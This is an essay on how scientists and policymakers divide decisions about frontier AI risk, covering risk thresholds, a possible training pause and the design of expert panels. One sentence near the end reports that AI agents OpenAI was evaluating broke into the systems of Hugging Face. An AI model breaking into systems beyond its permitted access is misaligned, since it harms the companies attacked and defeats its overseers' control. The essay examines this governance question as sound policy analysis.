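# How scientists and policymakers divide decisions about AI risk and when to act on it

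## What scientists and policymakers each contribute to decisions on AI risk

Most decisions about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence need both scientists and policymakers. Scientists and engineers study what AI systems can do and what harm they might cause. Elected politicians, and the officials who answer to them, decide what a country will permit and how much risk it will accept. Much of the difficulty is in working out which part of a decision belongs to which group.

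One such decision is whether governments should pause the training of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) follows Anderljung and colleagues in defining frontier systems more narrowly, as "highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities". Applying that definition requires first judging how dangerous a model is, so the first definition is better suited to a debate about that danger.

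A pause temporarily halts a defined kind of AI development, such as all training runs above a stated amount of computing power. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, which requires an agreed way to measure that growth. Both ideas became practical political issues in 2026, with public calls to slow AI development and, in June, the US suspension of two models.

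No single profession can determine whether AI development should be paused. A machine-learning researcher can estimate what next year's models will do, though perhaps without much confidence. She has no particular expertise on whether a rival state would join a pause, or on what wages and medicines would be lost in a year's delay. Diplomats and economists know more about those matters, and lawyers know whether a government has the power to switch off a private company's computers. Suppose they all did their work perfectly and agreed that a pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent but cause a large economic loss. Someone would still have to judge whether halving the risk was worth that loss.

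### Risk assessment and risk management

Regulators of toxic chemicals met this difficulty decades ago, and the terms "risk assessment" and "risk management" come from them. Risk assessment is estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Risk management is deciding what to do about an assessed risk, including what level to accept. The classic source for both terms is the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book. The Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), written by a later committee, described the Red Book as the first codification of the approach.

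Congress ordered the study after US agencies made bitterly disputed rulings on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and critics blamed the way the agencies handled the science. Congress wanted to know, among other things, whether a separate organisation should do the scientific work. The committee, which sat from October 1981 to January 1983, divided the assessment of a chemical into four steps: whether the substance causes a given illness, how the probability of illness changes with the dose, how much of it people encounter, and what overall risk follows, with the uncertainties stated. It called the next task, weighing possible regulations against one another, risk management, and included value judgements about acceptable risk and reasonable cost in that task.

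However, the committee thought that risk assessment itself involved policy choices. The largest animal study on record had used 24,000 animals and was designed only to find the dose that raised the incidence of tumours by 1 per cent. Regulators often cared about much smaller risks, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. To estimate these, assessors fitted a mathematical curve to the high-dose results and extended it to low doses. The committee showed five such curves that fitted the same data about equally well but diverged, sometimes widely, at low doses. There were biological reasons to doubt at least one of them, but the data could not settle the choice among the rest, so the estimated risk depended heavily on which curve assessors chose. The committee called choices of this kind "risk assessment policy" and asked agencies to explain each one in writing.

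The National Research Council committee also advised against moving risk assessment to a separate organisation. It wanted a clear conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management, but with assessors and managers still talking to each other, because assessors in a distant body would respond more slowly to what regulators needed to know. It found no clear advantage in any one administrative structure. It thought the basic problem was a shortage of data, which moving staff would not fix. The same caution applies to proposals for a new AI risk agency, which would start with the evidence that already exists.

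### Questions that science cannot answer yet

Some facts stay out of reach for longer than a decision can wait. In 1972 the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science*, proposed the word "trans-scientific" for such cases. A trans-scientific question is a question of fact that science cannot at present answer, though one can state it in scientific terms. (Weinberg also applied the word to some questions of value, such as which branches of science deserve money. The narrower sense is more useful for separating facts from values.)

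His main example concerned radiation. In high-dose experiments, 30 roentgens of X-rays, or roughly 30,000 millirems, doubled the rate of spontaneous mutation in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies considered acceptable at the time, would raise the rate by 0.5 per cent. To check this directly at the 95 per cent confidence level, an experimenter would need about 8 billion mice. At 60 per cent confidence the number falls to 195 million, which is still impractical, so researchers cannot find the answer by direct experiment, even though a definite one exists.

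Rare accidents raise a similar problem. Engineers of the time put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at about one in 10 million per reactor per year. They would have had to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to check this figure by observation, so they calculated it from component failure rates instead. They had no proof that they had thought of every way a reactor could fail.

One question of this kind is whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future AI system that matched people across a wide range of tasks, would escape its developers' control. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) studied a related dispute over whether AGI will transform society at all. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they argue that a detailed understanding of current AI does not allow anyone to say with certainty what AGI will be like. In their account, the experts disagree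 over whether intelligence needs a biological basis, what period a forecast should cover and whether technical progress will continue on its current course. Knowing how to build today's models does not settle these disagreements, although it surely narrows the range of reasonable answers.

Harvey Brooks's letter *Science and Trans-Science*, a reply to Weinberg's article of the same title, separates questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. Many questions about AI seem to be of the second kind, since researchers can test a model once it exists. Those tests are little help to a government considering a pause, because researchers can run them only after the model has been trained.

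Weinberg thought scientists still had a role in such debates. He gave them the duty "to make clear where science ends and trans-science begins", and complained that neither side in the quarrel over low-level radiation had been willing to do it. He drew these distinctions himself for the supersonic airliner, then controversial in the United States. He considered the link between stronger sunlight and skin cancer a scientific question for scientists to settle among themselves. He thought the effect of engine exhaust on the ozone layer was partly trans-scientific, and that formal hearings with cross-examination might help. He left the decision whether to build the aircraft to politics, because it depended on what else the country might do with the money.

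### Three models of the relation

Weinberg began his article by criticising the popular view that scientists supply the means and politicians choose the ends. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had described that view in 1963 as one of three ways of joining science to politics. *Habermas’ Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (Sager, 2007) summarises the three.

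In a technocracy, experts in effect decide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces the model to a belief in "objective necessities" such as growth and security, and leaders earn legitimacy by using expert advice to achieve them. If AI were governed this way, the government would order a halt when a scientific panel found that the danger had passed some level. The weakness is that someone on the panel would have chosen that level, and the public would have had no chance to argue about what sort of security it wanted.

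Habermas used the term "decisionism" for the view that Weinberg criticised. On this view, values are subjective and beyond rational argument, so leaders must simply choose among them or add up people's preferences. A government might announce that it means to keep its lead in AI at a stated risk of accident, and ask its advisers for the cheapest way to do so. This has the advantage of keeping experts modest, but people often learn what they want by finding out what it takes to get it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, give a hypothetical case from climate policy. A government aims to hold warming below 2°C at the least cost, and its taxes and subsidies lead to a great expansion of bioenergy. Growing the crops changes how people use land, which could add to emissions, and food prices may rise. The government then has to add food security to its objectives, and may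 have to reconsider the 2°C goal itself.

Habermas preferred the pragmatic model, in which experts and politicians work together without a hierarchy and revise ends and means as they learn. For example, a government might plan to stop all large training runs for a year. Its advisers might report that companies would stockpile chips during that year and begin far larger runs as soon as it ended. The government could then pace training runs instead of stopping them, or realise that its aim had been to gain time for safety research, and fund that research. Politicians would probably not have foreseen the stockpiling, and the advisers would have no authority to change the aim.

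Edenhofer and Kowarsch favour a version of the pragmatic model, but complain that many accounts of it never explain what researchers can contribute to a dispute about values, or how their work stays reliable once values enter it. They propose that researchers map the alternative policies and the practical consequences of each. They still leave the final weighing of objectives to fair democratic procedures, so someone must have the power to decide when the discussion ends.

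There is little evidence on how well the different models for dividing decisions between scientists and policymakers perform. Sager surveyed alcohol prevention policy in the Swiss cantons and found the best overall results where administrators dominated and kept strong ties to the scientific community. That arrangement seems closer to technocracy than to the model Habermas preferred. But Sager measured the design and output of policies, while Habermas was concerned about legitimacy. Alcohol prevention is also very different from frontier AI.

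### The arguments from accountability and expertise

The first argument for letting politicians make the final decision on acceptable risk is accountability. A pause in AI training would deprive some people of their income, while continued training might expose others to danger they never agreed to. The 1983 committee attributed part of the anger over chemicals to the unequal distribution of the costs and benefits of regulation. Voters can remove a politician who distributes such burdens badly, but they can't remove a scientific panel.

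Experts also have no privileged knowledge of values. An engineer who understands how a model works does not know from this how much danger other people should bear. Weinberg quotes the political theorist Harold Laski, who wrote that when an expert's judgement goes beyond fact, the expert's values have "no special validity". Policymakers are less accountable for harm that would arrive after the next election or in another country. That is a reason to improve political representation, but it does not give experts a better claim to choose for everyone.

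On questions of fact, the argument favors scientists. A vote cannot change what a model can do, and a government that gets the facts wrong will fail by its voters' own standards. *Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement* (2026), published in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, presents expertise as part of "government for the people" and argues that it needs protection from political capture. Weinberg gave the example of a boiling water reactor. All experts agreed that if every safety rod failed at the moment the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless engineers had taken further measures. He thought public debate could only confuse the matter.

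He added that experts did not agree on whether all the rods could ever fail together, so their authority did not extend to that question. Values can also enter the factual work. Edenhofer and Kowarsch point out that words such as "risk" and "efficiency" express approval or disapproval, and an expert who accepts a claim on incomplete evidence takes on inductive risk, the risk that the claim is wrong. The philosopher Matthew Brown accepts that science should direct policy, but only if the public has democratic control over the aims and activities of science.

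Outsiders may improve technical decisions too. Weinberg observed that American reactors, designed under public scrutiny, had containment shells when Soviet pressurised water reactors did not, and he partly credited public participation. He also feared that political pressure over emergency cooling systems would force a decision before the experiments were complete. Both points could apply to AI, and they make it hard to keep the public out of the factual debate altogether.

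### What is unusual about AI

The division of labour depends on governments finding experts with no stake in the answer, which is difficult in AI. Fisher and Severini describe the experts to whom policymakers have often deferred as an overlapping set of computer scientists, technology leaders and think-tank researchers. An executive who plays down the danger has products to sell, while the investor Marc Andreessen has accused chief executives who call for regulation of wanting to shut out new competitors. An interest in the outcome does not make a claim false, but officials have no simple way to correct for it.

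Chemical companies also had a stake in the answer, but outsiders have less access to the evidence on AI. An independent laboratory can buy a chemical and feed it to mice, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer grants access.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, illustrates both this problem and the speed of the field. The experts worked as assessors in the 1983 sense, setting out the evidence without recommending policies. They stopped writing on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published in January, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had beaten every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. One result was a breakthrough that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to bear the new results in mind, and acknowledged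 that there was no public information on what o3 could do in the real world.

The chemical committee took fifteen months over its work, and its subject did not change in that time. Fourie considers it close to impossible to build a lasting set of rules for systems that change as fast as AI. That may be too pessimistic about laws that set duties and leave the technical details open, but such laws weaken the division of authority. A fixed technical limit written into a statute may soon be out of date, but if the legislature leaves the limit to an agency that can act quickly, officials and their technical advisers will end up deciding how much risk is acceptable.

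## Separating factual questions from value judgements

The question of whether to pause training beyond today's frontier for six months is too large for any one group to answer. An adviser can split it into smaller questions and pass each one to people with the knowledge or authority to answer it. The steps below are one way to do this.

1. Write down the decision exactly, including who must stop doing what, for how long, and what will happen if nobody orders a halt.
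2. List everything a person would have to believe in order to favour the halt.
3. Take each item and imagine that everyone agreed on the facts. If people could still disagree, the item contains a value judgement. Try to separate that judgement from the facts around it.
4. Ask whether anyone could settle the factual part by observation before the decision is due. If not, treat it as trans-scientific.
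5. Send questions of fact to the people with the most relevant evidence, and questions of value to people who answer to the public. If an item will not split, ask both groups to work on it together and to write down the choice they make.

For the six-month halt, the result might look like this:

| Sub-question | Kind | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which training runs count as "beyond today's frontier"? | Mixed | Engineers propose a measure, such as computing power; the regulator chooses the line |
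| What can the best current models do? | Factual | Evaluators with access to the models, including some from outside the companies |
| How likely are people to lose control of the next models? | Trans-scientific | AI safety researchers and risk modellers, who give a range and their reasons |
| Would a six-month halt make that less likely? | Trans-scientific | Safety researchers, with economists who study how companies would use the time |
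| Could inspectors detect a forbidden training run? | Factual | Chip and data-centre engineers, with intelligence agencies |
| Would rival states comply? | Trans-scientific | Diplomats, intelligence analysts and arms-control specialists |
| Does the government have the legal power to enforce a halt? | Factual where the law is clear | Government lawyers and, in a dispute, the courts |
| What would people lose through the delay? | Mixed | Economists and medical researchers estimate the losses; legislators decide how much each one matters |
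| What level of risk is acceptable? | Evaluative | The legislature, or a regulator acting on its instructions, after hearing from the public |
| Whom may a government expose to that risk? | Evaluative | The legislature, together with other governments whose citizens would share the risk |

Answers about compliance and enforcement from experts outside computer science can matter as much as answers from safety researchers. Suppose safety researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent without a halt, 1 per cent if every major state stops, and 1.8 per cent if rivals ignore the halt. If diplomats see a 50 per cent chance that rivals will comply, a halt lowers the risk to 1.4 per cent. If they see a 10 per cent chance, a halt lowers the risk only to about 1.7 per cent, less than half the reduction.

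Estimating the risk of misuse also takes information from more than one group. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while regulators have intelligence on who might want to do harm and where society is vulnerable. For loss of control, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no useful record of past cases. Experts have to estimate the risk using models and judgement, and a single figure would hide how little they know.

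The question of what society loses by delaying AI involves both facts and value judgements, which can be separated. Officials may need to specifically seek estimates of the lost income and delayed treatments, because AI law tends to concentrate on harm. Fourie criticises the EU's AI Act for having no mechanism to assess benefits alongside risks.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Legislators who have decided how much risk to accept need to express that decision in a form engineers can use, such as a risk threshold. A risk threshold is a level of risk, combining likelihood and severity, above which an activity is unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the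 public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or halt. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote one that OpenAI set for AI systems that speed up AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it allows a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

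Evaluators can test a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate the harm it will cause, but those abilities are only part of the risk. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen is less dangerous if few people want to make one, or if those people cannot get access to the model.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A regulator or company states the risk it will accept, builds a risk model of how an AI model's abilities could lead to the harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack with mass casualties. Analysts believe that ten groups attempt such an attack each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. Their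 combined chance is about 1 in 10,000, so the model could at most double it. The capability threshold is then the ability to double each group's chance of success, and evaluators can design tests for that. If only two groups were trying, the model could add five times as much to each group's chance under the same limit.

The number of groups is a fact about the world outside the model, and few companies track such facts. Stelling and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of twelve developers and found that ten committed to tracking little besides their models' capabilities.

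Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, because the estimates in a real case would be too uncertain. They also expect companies to favour low estimates when a decision depends on the result. As one remedy, they suggest asking different experts about each step, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. For most decisions they would rely on capability thresholds, which can also serve as triggers that governments and companies agree on in advance.

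The clearest value judgement in the invented case is the limit of 1 in 10,000. A company that sets a capability threshold without stating such a limit has still accepted some level of risk, but outsiders can't see what it is.

### One probability and two verdicts

People who agree on the facts may still set different limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of regulators' limits on the likelihood of accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, the UK Health and Safety Commission treated a yearly likelihood of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment treated 1 in a billion as unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion as acceptable.

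Suppose two countries adopted these limits for AI, each with the support of its public. Experts in both agree that releasing a certain model would add 1 in 10 million to the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The country with the British limits could approve the release, since the risk is a tenth of the level it accepts. The country with the Swiss limits would refuse, since the risk is a hundred times the level it calls unacceptable. More research would not bring them together, because they have no factual disagreement. (The real limits apply to different activities, so they do not prove that the Swiss are more cautious in general.)

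A country that refuses to accept a risk from AI might face it anyway, because an attacker can use a model from almost anywhere. US nuclear regulators can limit their calculation of group risk to people living within 50 miles of a plant, but Koessler and colleagues think an AI threshold may have to count harm in every country. A government that counts only harm to its own citizens is also accepting risk for people in other countries.

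### Who sets the thresholds

Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that regulators are "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, although they encouraged companies to start experimenting with them. The thresholds concern harm to people outside the company, and a company that has already built a model has strong reasons to find the model's risk acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the aviation regulator in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents rather than leaving it to individual companies.

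In 2026, frontier AI companies were still setting their own limits on acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers mainly used their own capability thresholds to decide whether a risk was acceptable, and applied them in different ways. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve frameworks. None explained how the company had chosen its risk tolerance, and almost none mentioned seeking guidance from regulators or the public. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For misuse, xAI set its cutoff at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company stated what probability of such harm it would accept, so these criteria are closer to severity scales than to risk thresholds.

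Some companies also tied their safeguards to what competitors did. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer built a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because its own model would then add only a little risk. If several companies reason this way, total risk can keep growing while each stays within its own limit.

Two important sets of rules still depend on documents the companies write themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, so a company could reduce its legal exposure by promising less. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act is more demanding because companies that sign it must apply criteria for accepting risk and include a safety margin for uncertainty. They still submit their own frameworks, however, and the code sets no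 common figure for acceptable risk.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that technologists have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation. They say companies and AI safety organisations have set their own risk tolerances for AI because no public body has agreed on one. They also say these groups have used a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify lower safety standards, especially for military systems. They rely partly on the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. Starr himself recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, but recommending a limit is different from deciding on one, as long as someone else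 has the power to reject the recommendation.

Researchers in established safety engineering support part of the charge. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examined how safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, are used in AI. Aerospace engineers develop the safety case throughout an aircraft's design, whereas frontier AI researchers have tended to write it after development and to rely on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. This suggests that AI developers have weakened a method they borrowed, but it does not establish that they have displaced democratic control over risk.

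The companies can argue in their defence that they are keeping a public promise. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". Some also describe their work as provisional. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) "exploratory", and Meta said it hoped that publishing its approach would encourage research on measuring risks and benefits. This is a reasonable defence of setting thresholds when nobody else has, but it does not explain why so few of the companies consulted outsiders.

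### Whether facts and values can be separated

Some critics would reject the table above because they think its factual rows already contain values. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, argue that dangers are real but that there is no such thing as "objective risk", because an assessor must choose which consequences to count and in what units. Between 1950 and 1970, for example, accidental deaths in coal mines fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per worker. The two measures diverged because each miner was producing more coal. A government that needed a certain amount of coal might prefer the first measure, and a union leader the second. Similarly, an AI company could report fewer harmful answers per million conversations in a year when its model harmed more people, because more people were using it.

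The wording of a result also affects people's decisions. Kunreuther and Slovic describe an experiment in which people imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some saw their chances of surviving and others saw the equivalent chances of dying. The share who chose radiation was 18 per cent under one wording and 44 per cent under the other. The wording influenced doctors as much as everyone else.

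Definitions in AI can contain value judgements. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which gives less weight to other kinds of work. Some researchers leave out physical tasks, while others would require a machine to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A panel forecasting the arrival of AGI could give a different date for each definition, and it could not choose between the definitions on technical knowledge alone.

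The critics are right that people make value judgements well before anyone sets a limit, and scientists make them again when they decide how much proof to demand. The distinction between facts and values is still useful, because although the minister and the union leader can argue about which measure of mining deaths to use, once they have chosen one, the figure depends on the facts and not on what either of them prefers.

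In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a later National Research Council committee accepted much of the objection. The 1983 committee had treated the final description of a risk as a summary that needed little further judgement. The 1996 committee called this view "seriously deficient". It said that a good decision needs science that is relevant as well as correct, and that experts cannot determine alone which science is relevant.

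The National Academies' committee proposed combining analysis and deliberation at every stage. It defined analysis as the use of rigorous, replicable methods to answer factual questions, under rules that an expert community accepts. Deliberation is any process in which people raise issues and consider them together, and it would include officials and affected citizens as well as scientists. The committee wanted deliberation to begin when people define the problem. Agencies often invited comments only after most of the work was done, and the committee thought this caused resentment.

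One of the National Academies' cases shows how value judgements can guide a scientific study without dictating its results. Chester, Pennsylvania, a largely low-income, African American city, already had two oil refineries and a trash incinerator when a plant to clean contaminated soil was proposed. The state agency planned to estimate only the extra illness that the new plant would cause. Community representatives objected that residents already bore more than their share of pollution, and the regional office of the US Environmental Protection Agency then agreed to study all the pollution in the city together. The residents' view of fairness had changed what the scientists would measure.

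For a six-month AI halt, this would mean consulting workers, security officials and other affected groups before the analysts begin. These groups might ask for estimates of job losses or of the effects on small developers, and they might object to the options being compared. In the 1970s, analysts compared the risks of coal and nuclear power without considering slower growth in energy demand. An assessment that compared a halt only with business as usual would similarly omit pacing.

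The committee admitted that little was known systematically about which forms of public participation work. It also warned that wider deliberation takes time and money, and can help people who gain from delay. This is a serious problem for a halt, because a consultation could easily last longer than six months. However, the committee accepted that an agency could handle routine decisions with little participation if people had properly deliberated over the procedure for making them. A government could debate risk limits at length before any emergency, then let its regulator apply them quickly when a dangerous model appears.

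### Finding out what risk the public accepts

Regulators can infer how much risk people will accept from the risks they already run, such as driving. But people choose to drive, and Kunreuther and Slovic report that the public is more averse to risks that are involuntary, unfairly distributed or outside their control. A limit derived from driving would therefore probably be too loose for AI.

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues, and many have settled on a 1 in a million risk of death per year for an individual. Copying a limit is quick, but an industry's limit partly reflects its benefits, and the benefits of AI may not resemble those of any other industry. Shipping regulators dealt with a similar problem by calculating how much benefit aviation provided for each death it risked, and applying the same ratio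 to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which for AI would leave out a scientific discovery that earned the developer nothing.

A regulator can also ask people directly, through a public consultation or a panel. Given the lung cancer experiment, it would be wise to describe each risk both as deaths and as survivals, and to check whether the answers change. Few people have a settled view on the difference between a risk of 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. They may find it easier to say whether they would wait six months longer for a new medicine to reduce the chance of catastrophe.

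Kunreuther and Slovic would give affected people power over the outcome. They describe guidelines for siting hazardous-waste plants that let a community investigate a proposal, negotiate its terms and refuse it, and they report that these guidelines have helped a number of projects succeed. A town cannot refuse an AI model this way, because its residents would still live with the consequences if everyone else accepted it. The nearest equivalent is probably a vote in an elected legislature after a citizens' panel has examined the evidence, but people in other countries would still have no say.

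## Setting up an expert panel and its mandate

Once a government has separated its factual questions from its value judgements, its own officials can answer some of the factual ones, but for a decision as large as a halt in AI training it will probably want a panel of outside experts too. Whoever drafts the panel's mandate has to decide who the members are and who appoints them, what they must report on and how often, whether they may recommend policy, who approves their text, what confidential evidence they can see, and what the government must do with their findings, including whether the panel can force a response.

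Several bodies already advise governments on advanced AI. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and its experts have published 2025 and 2026 editions. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the European Commission appointed a scientific panel in June 2026 to help enforce the EU's AI Act. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models and give advice from inside government. The table compares these bodies with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, an older body that gives governments much more control over the text.

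| Choice | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU scientific panel | UK and US institutes | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Britain chose the chair, who chooses the writers | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission | Government departments hire staff | Elected scientific bureau, mostly from governments' nominees |
| May it recommend policy? | No | No | Yes, on enforcing the AI Act | Yes, to its own government | No |
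| Who approves the text? | Chair and writers | The panel | The panel | The institute, within its department | Governments approve the summary line by line |
| Can it see confidential evidence? | No right of access | No right of access | Through the Commission, for a few members at a time | By agreement with developers | No right of access |
| How often does it report? | About once a year | Once a year, plus short briefs | When a task or alert arises | When it finishes a test | Every six to seven years |
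| Can it force a response? | No | No | The regulator must consider an alert within two weeks | No | No |

### Who appoints the members

A government that appoints its own advisers can act quickly, but it can also pick people who agree with it. The EU tries to limit this through published criteria. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission holds a public call and appoints up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU or European Free Trade Association countries. Members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission filled all 60 places, and the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists two Americans, two Canadians and a Chinese researcher among the members.

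The United Nations gave more governments a say in choosing its panel. Under the panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied.

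This procedure gave the panel broad support but also exposed its membership to a political vote. The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote in August 2025. When it voted on the members in February 2026, the United Nations recorded 117 states in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Inquirer reported that the American delegate complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members and said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel. For advice on a halt, the American objection may matter more than the 117 votes in favour, because most of the leading developers are based in the United States.

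The chair of the International AI Safety Report makes most of the appointments. Britain chose Bengio for the role. Under the procedures for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and senior advisers, while states nominate a separate advisory panel. This is fast and puts expertise ahead of national balance, but it makes the report depend heavily on the chair's judgement.

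Scientists could also organise the work themselves. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani argues that the AI field has ways to produce evidence and a few ways to summarise it, but no way to form a consensus. He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, take on this task, starting with pilots that borrow from the climate panel. No government could fill such a body with its supporters. However, many of the conference's researchers work for AI companies or take their money, and few know much about whether rival states would comply with a halt. Governments would also not be obliged to read the result.

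Company employees are a problem for every method of appointment. Four of the UN panel's forty members work mainly for large US technology firms, according to Oweke's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The EU's rule would exclude them and many of the people who know most about unreleased models, so a panel with such a rule needs another way to get that knowledge, such as hearings or a right to see documents.

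The same experts often sit on several panels. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Charlotte Stix and Maksym Andriushchenko helped write the 2026 report and are also on the EU panel. This is natural in a young field, but a minister who hears the same answer from all three bodies should not count it as three independent opinions.

### Whether the panel may recommend policy

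Under its procedures, the International AI Safety Report "will not make policy recommendations". Under the UN resolution, the panel's yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the panel is confined to non-military uses of AI. These limits on policy advice reflect the view that experts have no special authority over values. They also let governments with opposed policies take part without endorsing each other's laws. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists China, India and the EU among those that nominated advisers, but does not list the United States.

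The drawback is that someone else will tell the public what the findings mean. When the UN panel launched its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reported. As a political official, he was entitled to draw that conclusion, but many people who heard it probably took it for the scientists' advice.

Panel members themselves find it hard to keep to the rule against making recommendations. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes one member, Qinghua Lu, making a recommendation that few people would object to: "we need to adapt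 existing safeguards and develop new ones".

Other advisers can recommend policies. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission on new technologies, does so on request or on its own initiative, and in November 2026 it issued the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. A ban on recommendations would make little sense for a group whose task is to discuss values. For a scientific panel, a sensible compromise is to allow conditional advice and leave the choice of risk limit to the government. The panel could write, for example, that if the government wants to keep the yearly risk of some catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, a six-month halt would probably not be enough.

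Banning a panel from making recommendations does not make its report neutral, as the dispute over the UN panel's definition of AI shows. Salvaggio (2026) compares official definitions since 2019 in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. That year the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the reference to design in 2024. The UN panel's version describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. Salvaggio argues that the panel was apparently trying to be neutral but took a political position, because its definition will lead readers to look at what a system does and forget who built it.

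Salvaggio is right that the choice of words is not purely scientific, for the same reason that definitions of AGI are not, but it is less clear that the wording has done harm. Courts can hold a car's manufacturer liable even if the legal definition of a car doesn't mention manufacturers. Salvaggio quotes a passage in which the panel blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions", so its members still pointed to human responsibility despite the definition. Those who write a panel's mandate could reduce such disputes by asking the panel to explain its main definitions and say what each one leaves out.

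### Who approves the text

Scientists write the climate panel's long assessments, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The main benefit is political, because officials who have agreed to every sentence can hardly dismiss the summary at the next negotiation. They also have to read it closely before they agree. States considering a joint halt in AI training would need a shared account of the danger, and this procedure would give them one.

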